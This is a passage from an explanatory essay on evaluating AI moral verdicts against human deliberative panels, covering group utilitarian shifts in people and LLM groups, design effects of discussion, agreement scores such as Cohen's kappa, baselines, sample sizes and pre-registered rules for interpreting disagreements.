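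One possible reason for the shift is that groups felt less stress than individuals after judging the dilemmas. It is unclear whether lower stress improves moral judgment, because a calmer person may think more clearly about saving five lives or may stop noticing what is terrible about killing someone.

Ordinary conformity does not fully explain the shift towards utilitarian judgements either. *Moral conformity in a digital world* cites evidence that people conform to a majority that defends moral rules but not to one that favours the best consequences, and that people who make consequence-based choices can damage their reputations. These social pressures should make groups less utilitarian.

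#### Which process drives the shift

A person might approve of pushing a man in front of a boxcar to save five others because they care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or are quick to act. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, a preprint that Marta Rokosz and colleagues later published in *Cognition*, used a mathematical model to separate these explanations.

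In models of this type, a person decides based on consequences with probability C. If they do not, they follow the moral rule with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. When a rule forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the probability of approving it is C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). If the forbidden act would instead do more harm than good, the probability is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

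The values in the table are invented. The row for individuals has C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, and each other row changes one of these numbers.

| | Push a man to save five people | Push a man to save a parked car | Keep a promise to treat one patient with a drug that five others need more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Group cares more about consequences (C = 0.4) | 55% | 15% | 45% |
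| Group cares less about rules (N = 0.125) | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Group is less averse to acting (I = 0.125) | 55% | 35% | 75% |

All three kinds of group approve 55% of the time in the traditional dilemma in the first column, so that case can't be used to distinguish them. The parked car case identifies the group that really cares about consequences, because that group becomes less willing to push. The promise case distinguishes the other two.

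Rokosz and colleagues found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but found no difference in sensitivity to moral rules or in aversion to acting. On this evidence, groups give more weight to the good an action would do and are not simply more relaxed about breaking rules.

The shift may therefore look like an improvement to a utilitarian and a mistake to a deontologist. Whoever is right, if putting people in a group predictably changes their verdict, organisers need to know whether the reasons exchanged or the group setting caused the change before they treat it as the result of careful thought.

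### Groups of AI agents

AI agents show a similar shift. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment of how acceptable the action was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

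In personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm a person directly, the groups gave higher ratings. Across all the models, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. Ratings rose for every model, though for GPT-4.1 they rose reliably only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly.

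The copies did not differ in life experience or expertise, so sharing what each of them knew cannot have caused the shift. This makes it less certain that a similar shift in people comes from pooling knowledge, although people and AI agents may shift for different reasons.

The paper's account of those reasons is less convincing than its evidence for the shift. It reports that the AI groups became more impartial, meaning they gave more equal weight to everyone's interests. But in its table of results by model, the estimates for impartiality are negative for five of the six models, and those for willingness to cause direct harm are positive for five. If positive numbers mean an increase, as the labels suggest, most of the groups became more willing to cause harm and not more impartial. The models are also no longer current, so newer ones may behave differently.

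A committed verdict normally comes from a model answering alone, so this shift would not affect it. The shift would matter if organisers had several AI agents debate the case first to improve the verdict. The debate could push the agents in the same direction as the human panel, and the extra agreement would look like better judgment. Organisers testing a group of agents should also record the verdict the model gives alone.

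### Agreement without shared insight

An AI can also lean towards the greater good without being in a group. Suppose the hospital could relieve five badly burned children by moving their pain to an adult patient who has refused to take it. In an invented result, 44 of 100 panel members privately approve before discussion and 45 afterwards, but eight of the ten groups jointly approve. The AI also approves, so its verdict matches those of most groups but not the private views of most members.

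The AI and the panel can both approve for reasons that don't show approving is right, even if they have had no contact and share no sources. The AI may approve because training left it inclined to count how many people benefit, and the groups may approve because no member wanted to be the one to argue for leaving five children in pain.

Two such tendencies can produce a lot of agreement over a whole set of cases. Suppose the groups and the AI each approve the sacrifice in 80% of cases, chosen independently at random. They will agree in 68% of cases without responding to any details of the cases. Two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would agree equally often. If the groups and the AI each approved only half the time, they would agree in 50% of cases.

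Organisers can check whether an AI approves sacrifices regardless of their benefit by including cases where harming someone without consent would achieve very little. In one version, the hospital could transfer five children's agony to an unwilling patient. In another, it could transfer one child's mild headache to him. A panel that weighs consequences should be much less willing to approve the second transfer. An AI that simply tends to approve sacrifices will approve both, and so disagree with the panel about the headache.

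The effect of discussion on the original question of payment is harder to predict. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who discussed how to divide limited resources chose less equal divisions that benefited the worst-off. Discussion might therefore make a panel more impressed by the reduction in total pain or more worried about the poor volunteers, so organisers cannot assume that every group effect favours the greatest total benefit.

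### Why 120 people can count as 43

People who have talked to one another no longer give independent answers, so their answers provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. For example, if 120 people deliberate in 12 groups of 10, the members of each group hear the same stories from one another, so they may change their minds together.

The within-group correlation measures how much groupmates resemble one another. It is 0 if they are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer. Suppose 120 people discuss a case in groups of ten, and the correlation afterwards is 0.2. Because each person has nine groupmates, the variance of the average answer is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be if the answers were independent. The average is therefore about as precise as one from 120 / 2.8 ≈ 43 independent people.

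This can change what organisers can justifiably conclude. If 60% of 120 independent people oppose a fee, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 69%, so a real majority probably opposes it. If the 120 answers carry only as much information as 43 independent ones, the interval widens to about 45% to 75%, and the majority might be due to chance.

Adding people to existing groups helps much less than forming new groups with them. The table is calculated for a constant correlation of 0.2.

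| Design | People | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of 10 | 120 | 43 |
| 24 groups of 5 | 120 | 67 |
| 12 groups of 20 | 240 | 50 |
| 24 groups of 10 | 240 | 86 |

Very small groups have a drawback too, because their members hear fewer points of view. Organisers should measure the correlation instead of assuming it. It could be lower than 0.2 if members mostly respond to the shared briefing, or much higher if they feel they have to agree with their group.

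Even with this correction, the calculation only concerns how precisely the panel shows what similar people would conclude after the same briefing. It does not make the members 43 independent sources of evidence about what is morally true.

### How to find out what the discussion did

It helps to use several separate groups and assign people to them at random. Groupmates should then be no more alike at the start than strangers, so if they become more alike, the discussion or something else that happened in the group is probably responsible. Random assignment also keeps friends from choosing to sit together and makes one-sided groups less likely.

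Comparing separate groups can also help distinguish polarisation from the effect of good reasons. Suppose some groups start with average support for a fee of 0.4 and others with 0.6. If they polarise, they might end at 0.3 and 0.7. If they all respond to the same strong arguments, they should end up closer together, perhaps at 0.35 and 0.4. Agreement between groups is therefore evidence against polarisation, but it doesn't rule out other distortions, because a shift like the utilitarian one or a slanted briefing would also move every group in the same direction.

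The groups provide stronger evidence if they don't communicate until they have finished. In a deliberative poll, they usually meet between sessions to question the same experts, and one group's clever question can influence all the others. Running two or three complete panels, each with its own members and speakers, avoids this but is expensive.

Organisers should hold private ballots before and after the discussion. The first shows what members thought when they arrived, and the second shows whether they changed their minds or merely went along with the group. If the panel also reaches a joint decision, organisers should report it alongside the private answers. A Delphi study already has this protection because it collects private answers in every round.

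Private ballots work only if members believe they are private. If a neighbour can read the form, or a moderator collects it with the member's name on it, members may give the same answers they would give in a show of hands. Even a secret ballot does not show whether a member who sincerely changed her mind did so because of an argument or because she admired the person who made it.

Organisers can measure the effect of discussion by including a no-discussion control arm, a group that reads the briefing but does not discuss it. They recruit everyone in the same way, then randomly assign each person to deliberate or only read. If both arms receive the same briefing and differ only in whether they talk, the difference between their final answers is the effect of the discussion. America in One Room had no such arm.

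People in a further arm could read the briefing and see other people's answers, but not their reasons. This adapts the experiment on risk in which people learned one another's positions without talking. The following invented results show the share of people who oppose a fee.

| What people received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Briefing | 50% | 55% |
| Briefing and other people's answers | 50% | 59% |
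| Briefing and discussion | 50% | 67% |

The briefing moved opinion by 5 points, and discussion moved it by another 12. People who saw others' answers without discussing them moved 4 points further than those who just read the briefing, so a wish to fit in, or trust in other people's judgment, might explain about a third of the discussion's effect. The other 8 points are more likely to reflect the reasons people gave, but they could also include the influence of a confident speaker or the discomfort of disagreeing face to face.

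To investigate those 8 points, organisers could have people write down the strongest arguments from the discussions and give them to new readers, who would answer without meeting anyone. If the readers' answers changed about as much as those of the people who talked, the arguments were probably enough to change people's minds. If their answers hardly changed, the effect depended on something about being in the room. That might be pressure or hearing a volunteer describe what another person's pain felt like, which a written summary can easily lose.

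## Scoring agreement and interpreting disagreement

When the panel has finished, the organisers have the AI's sealed verdicts and the members' private answers. To compare them, the organisers must use the rule they fixed beforehand to combine the members' answers on each case into a form that can be compared with the AI's verdict.

### Three scores from the same answers

The simplest rule treats the majority's answer as the panel's. It counts a 51 to 49 vote the same as a 95 to 5 vote, so in a close case the AI can gain or lose a point because two members changed their minds.

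Organisers can instead set a range, such as 40% to 60%, within which the panel counts as undecided, and leave those cases out because the verdict could easily have gone the other way. But close cases are often the hard ones, so excluding them makes an AI that is good only at easy questions look better than it should.

Another option is to keep the full distribution and score the AI by the share of members who agree with its verdict. This uses every answer, but no AI can score 100% when the panel is divided, and even a verdict that most members reject earns some credit.

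Here is how one AI does under each rule on five invented cases.

| Members who say yes | AI's verdict | Majority rule | Undecided from 40% to 60% | Share who agree with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Yes | Match | Match | 92% |
| 52% | No | Miss | Left out | 48% |
| 30% | No | Match | Match | 70% |
| 45% | Yes | Miss | Left out | 45% |
| 15% | Yes | Miss | Miss | 15% |
| Score | | 40% | 67% | 54% |

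An AI that sided with the majority every time would score only 71% in the last column.

The spread of the AI's replies shows how much one model varies from run to run, while the panel's distribution shows how far people disagree. The two are therefore not comparable, even when the figures match, as when 17 of 20 runs oppose a fee for pain-transfer volunteers and 85% of members oppose it too. Asking the AI to estimate the panel's split would not help, because its answer would be a prediction and not a verdict.

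For most purposes, a reasonable main score is how often the AI agrees with the panel's majority, counting only cases where the majority wins by a set margin, provided the organisers also report how many cases they left out and publish every member's answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose, as an illustration, that a panel and an AI each answer 50 yes-or-no cases, and each says yes 40 times.

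| | AI says yes | AI says no |
|---|---|---|
| Panel says yes | 34 | 6 |
| Panel says no | 6 | 4 |

The AI and the human panel agree on 38 of 50 cases, or 76%. But two judges who each said yes 80% of the time, without looking at the cases, would both say yes in 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest improvement possible, which here is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

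The kappa is low because the AI agreed with only four of the panel's ten "no" verdicts, shown in the bottom row of the table.

Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If the panel and the AI had each said yes 25 times and still agreed on 76% of cases, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.52. Kappas from different sets of cases are therefore hard to compare, so organisers should publish all four counts. Kappa is also imprecise in small tests. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.25 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6.

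### What to compare the score with

Zhu and Lazar point out that if a model matches 60% of a human rubric and no human has tried the same task, nobody can tell whether that score is below, at or above human level. The same applies to agreement with a panel.

An easy baseline for comparison is to always give the panel's more common answer. Answering yes to all 50 cases above would match the panel on 40 of them, or 80%, which is higher than the AI's agreement rate.

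*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) used data from more than 300 American trials in which the judge was asked to write down, before the jury's verdict, how they would have decided the case. This is a close precedent for comparing a committed verdict with a separate panel's conclusion, although a judge presides over the trial and so can influence the jury. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) reports that judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials that reached a verdict. Chance agreement was 62%, and kappa was 0.38. The juries convicted in about 70% of the trials, so a judge who always wrote "guilty" would have agreed with them only about 7 percentage points less often than the real judges did.

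Public opinion before deliberation is another baseline for the AI's score. If a quick survey matches the panel's conclusions as often as the AI does, the score is no evidence that the AI offers more than common opinion. Surveying separate people is fairer than using the panel's own first answers, which have an advantage in matching its conclusions because they come from the same members.

The most useful comparison is a second human panel, because it shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect. Such comparisons are rare, but some exist for British research ethics committees, which decide whether studies on people may go ahead. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three committees separately review the same 18 applications. Pairs of committees gave the same decision 76% of the time on average, against 66% expected by chance,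 and kappa was 0.29. The confidence interval is wide, from −0.06 to 0.73, because there were so few applications.

Most decisions were "provisional", meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information. Always answering "provisional" would have matched one of the committees on 16 of the 18 applications, more than either of the other two committees did (15 and 13).

Larger exercises show how much committees can differ on a single study. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017), 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, so two committees picked at random would have agreed 49% of the time. Twenty committees split 15 to 5 on a study of sleeping boxes for babies, a 61% chance of agreement. Committees can normally question the researchers, but these could not,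 which may have made some of them more cautious.

An AI can agree with a human panel more often than a second panel does, even if its judgment is no better than either panel's. Suppose two panels answer yes-or-no questions, and each independently has a 90% chance of giving the answer most such panels would give. The two panels will agree 82% of the time, but an AI that always gives the most common answer will agree with each of them 90% of the time.

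#### Swapping the AI for a person

Researchers who want to replace human raters with AI have built statistical tests around this comparison. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the AI better matches the rest. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, take at least three people's answers to each item, replace one at random with the AI's, and test whether the group agrees less. By default, the AI passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in only 95 of 201 combinations, even with the best prompt for each.

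Omar and colleagues find that about 100 items often suffice, and they recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa's. Below that, there is too little agreement among people for an AI to preserve. The test would suit experts who judge cases separately, but it would be very expensive for whole panels, since 100 cases with three panels each would require 300 panel conclusions. An AI can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters, so passing is little evidence that it understands, for example, the poorest members' objections to a fee.

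### From agreement to accuracy

Spencer estimates how often juries are right from how often they agree with judges, without knowing the correct verdicts. If judge and jury are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 77% agreement implies each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77.

The calculation also works if each is right only 13% of the time. Two terrible judges can agree as often as two good ones, so Spencer has to assume that the higher figure is correct. That seems safe for juries, but it is a substantial assumption for a panel considering a moral question on which its whole society may be prejudiced.

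Spencer also expects 87% to be too high, because judge and jury see the same evidence and live in the same community. If these influences add 6.5 percentage points to their agreement, the estimate drops to 82%, and if they add 13.7 points, it drops to 76%. In the 50-case illustration, the same calculation would make the AI and the panel each right 86% of the time. Shared sources, or just a shared habit of saying yes, could account for much of that 86%, which sounds much better than a kappa of 0.25.

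Any agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. Spencer cites figures from American trials in the 1950s showing that judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases the judge considered clear (91%), but in only 307 of the 516 the judge considered close (59%). A developer could raise an AI's score by choosing clearer cases. Organisers can make this visible by reporting separate scores for the cases on which a second panel agreed with the first and those on which it did not.

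### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the best simple baseline matches the panel 60% of the time, and the AI's true rate is 75%. Organisers need about 78 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided 5% test. If the baseline rate is 70%, they need about 640.

Matching the panel on 15 of 20 cases is enough to rule out a coin flip, but not the 60% baseline, which would match on 15 or more about 13% of the time.

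A citizens' assembly usually handles a few questions, so at three per assembly, 78 cases would take 26 assemblies. Deliberative polls with six moral cases per weekend would take 13 weekends.

Short panels cost less to run. According to Trace and Kolstoe, English research ethics committees have up to 18 members and consider about six studies in a four-hour meeting. At that pace, 78 cases would take 13 meetings, though new panelists would probably be slower.

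Short panels reach less settled conclusions. Suppose that in 15% of cases, at random, a short panel reaches the opposite conclusion to the one a long panel would have reached. The AI's agreement rate then falls from 75% to 67.5% and the baseline's from 60% to 57%. Because the gap is smaller, the organisers now need about 170 cases, or 28 meetings. Short panels may still be the better choice, but they save less than one would expect from the timetable.

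The alternative is to hold one long panel on a few decisive cases. Organisers could put 200 cases to the AI and, through a cheap opinion survey, to the public, then convene the panel only for a dozen where the AI's verdict differs from the public's first answer. On yes-or-no questions, the panel must side with one or the other.

An earlier example assumed that a panel would come round to the AI's verdict with probability 0.50 if the AI judged well and 0.15 if it repeated common opinion. On those invented figures, and if the cases are unrelated, a panel that came round on 6 of 12 cases would raise an observer's confidence that the AI judges well from 50% to 98%. But if a slanted briefing raises the 0.15 to 0.40, the same result would increase that confidence only to 56%. A dozen decisive cases can therefore be more informative than 78 ordinary ones, but only if the briefing comes from people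 who don't share the AI's sources. The score also doesn't measure how often the AI and the panel agree in general, because the organisers chose cases where the AI disagreed with the public.

With a limited budget, short panels seem best for testing whether an AI is roughly as reliable as another group of people, and a long panel seems best for testing whether its verdicts reflect anything the public initially misses.

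### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose the AI opposes a fee for pain-transfer volunteers and the panel votes for a capped one. The AI may be wrong, perhaps because it reused an argument about selling kidneys, or the panel may be wrong, perhaps because its most confident member needed surgery. They may also have assumed different facts, with the AI expecting nearly all volunteers to be poor and the panel expecting a mixture. Or the question may have no single right answer, because relieving pain and protecting the poor both matter and there is no one correct way to weigh them against each other.

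The direction of disagreements can help explain them. In Spencer's figures, the jury acquitted in 17.6% of trials where the judge would have convicted, and convicted in only 5.5% where the judge would have acquitted. Careless mistakes would probably be more evenly split. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges need less evidence to convict than juries do. Similarly, if an AI and a panel disagree on 12 cases about payment, and the AI opposes payment in 11 of them, they probably give different weight to some consideration, though this doesn't show whose weighting is better.

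Asking only one side to explain a disagreement is risky. Farrell and Givelber (*Liberation Reconsidered*, 2010) report that the 1950s study attributed 54% of disagreements to different views of the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. Those figures came entirely from judges, who were guessing what had moved the jurors. When Farrell and Givelber used data from jurors as well, they found that factors outside the law also affected judges' decisions. An AI's developer who attributed each disagreement to the panel's emotions would be making the same mistake as the judges, and would have a stronger motive to make it.

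### An AI that judges better than the panel

The most awkward possibility is that the AI disagrees with the panel because its judgment is better, since it would then lose points for being right. In this invented example, the panel is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and the first three AIs make any mistakes independently of the panel's mistakes.

| AI | Right | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
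| As good as the panel | 80% | 68% |
| Better than the panel | 90% | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the panel, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |

Better judgment raises the score here, but a perfect AI still scores lower than one that copies the panel. On topics where the panel is wrong more often than right, better judgment lowers the score. If the panel is right on only 40% of cases about a despised group, a perfect AI will agree with it 40% of the time, and an AI that is always wrong will agree with it 60% of the time.

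Hewitt and colleagues accept a version of this objection to DeliberationBench, acknowledging that an AI's influence on people may sometimes be better than a deliberative poll's. They suggest examining large differences between the two one at a time, and being especially suspicious of those that would profit the company that made the model. This is sensible, but whoever examines the differences has to use their own moral judgment, so the original problem of finding a judge remains.

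### Checking the disagreements

**A second unaided panel**, with new members and a briefing by different writers, can show whether the first panel's conclusion was a fluke. But organisers should not send it only the cases where the AI disagreed with the first panel. Suppose the second panel would reverse the first on 8 of the 50 cases in the earlier illustration, 4 where the AI had disagreed with the first panel and 4 where it had agreed. If the organisers rerun all 50, the AI still matches 38. If they rerun only the 12 disagreements and keep the other results, the AI matches 42, and its score rises from 76% to 84% although the AI has not changed.

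A second panel is also no help against a prejudice that the whole society shares.

Comparing reasons might show that the AI noticed something the panel overlooked. This is weak evidence on its own, because human panels often overlook things that other panels notice. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal medicine trial raised 130 different themes between them, but only eight of those came up in more than half of the committees.

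Language models also tend to produce long lists. Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in philosophers'. Most of the difference came from points about practical wisdom and framing, such as suggesting practical steps. The philosophers had slightly more points about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878).

A consideration the panel missed matters if it would have changed the panel's mind. To test this, a person can write up the AI's argument in plain words after the panel has voted, add the best reply, and give both to a fresh group. If the group agrees with the AI's verdict, that is some evidence that the first panel missed something important. But the argument might have persuaded the group without being sound, so the reply needs to come from someone who really opposes the AI's verdict.

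**Separating facts from values** is easier with an AI than with a panel. Before the vote, the organisers ask both the same factual questions, such as what share of volunteers would be poor. If the AI said 80% and the panel's typical answer was 30%, they ask the AI again in a new conversation and tell it to assume 30%. If it now accepts a capped fee, the disagreement was at least partly about facts. The organisers report the new answer separately from the committed verdict, which stands.

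But people do not always keep facts and values apart. *The American Jury*, which reports the 1950s jury study, suggests that when the evidence was close, jurors resolved their doubts in favor of the side they sympathized with. A panel member who dislikes the fee may for that reason expect a larger share of the volunteers to be poor.

Some disagreements remain even when people agree on the facts. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* describes an exercise in which 12 committees reviewed the same application, without their members knowing that other committees had it. The proposed trial of blood transfusion practices in premature babies would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out. All 12 committees discussed the opt-out. Nine eventually approved the trial, and the three that refused all considered opt-out consent unethical. An AI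 that refused for the same reason would have disagreed with most of the committees over a principle that some careful people hold.

**A rule written beforehand** prevents the organisers from choosing whichever reading suits them. They could seal it with the AI's verdicts. For example:

| What the checks find | How the disagreement counts |
|---|---|
| The second panel sides with the AI | The panel's conclusion is unsettled; no score |
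| Both panels are split nearly in half | No single answer established; no score |
| The AI changes its verdict when given the panel's factual assumptions | Factual; reported separately |
| A fresh group hears the AI's argument and the best reply, and sides with the AI | Some evidence for the AI |
| None of the above | Against the AI |

The organisers also need to apply the first two rows to cases where the AI and the first panel agreed. Otherwise, the rule will discount the AI's failures but count all its successes. They also need to set the order in which the rows apply, since more than one can apply to the same case.

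The rule in the last row will sometimes be unfair. An AI that opposed slavery in a slave-owning society might fail to persuade panel after panel of free citizens, and the rule would count each failure against it. The strict rule is still better for deciding whether to trust an AI, because a more forgiving one would let a developer excuse any bad verdict by claiming that people were not yet wise enough to appreciate it. The organisers should publish the AI's argument in every case they count against it, so that later readers can judge the argument.
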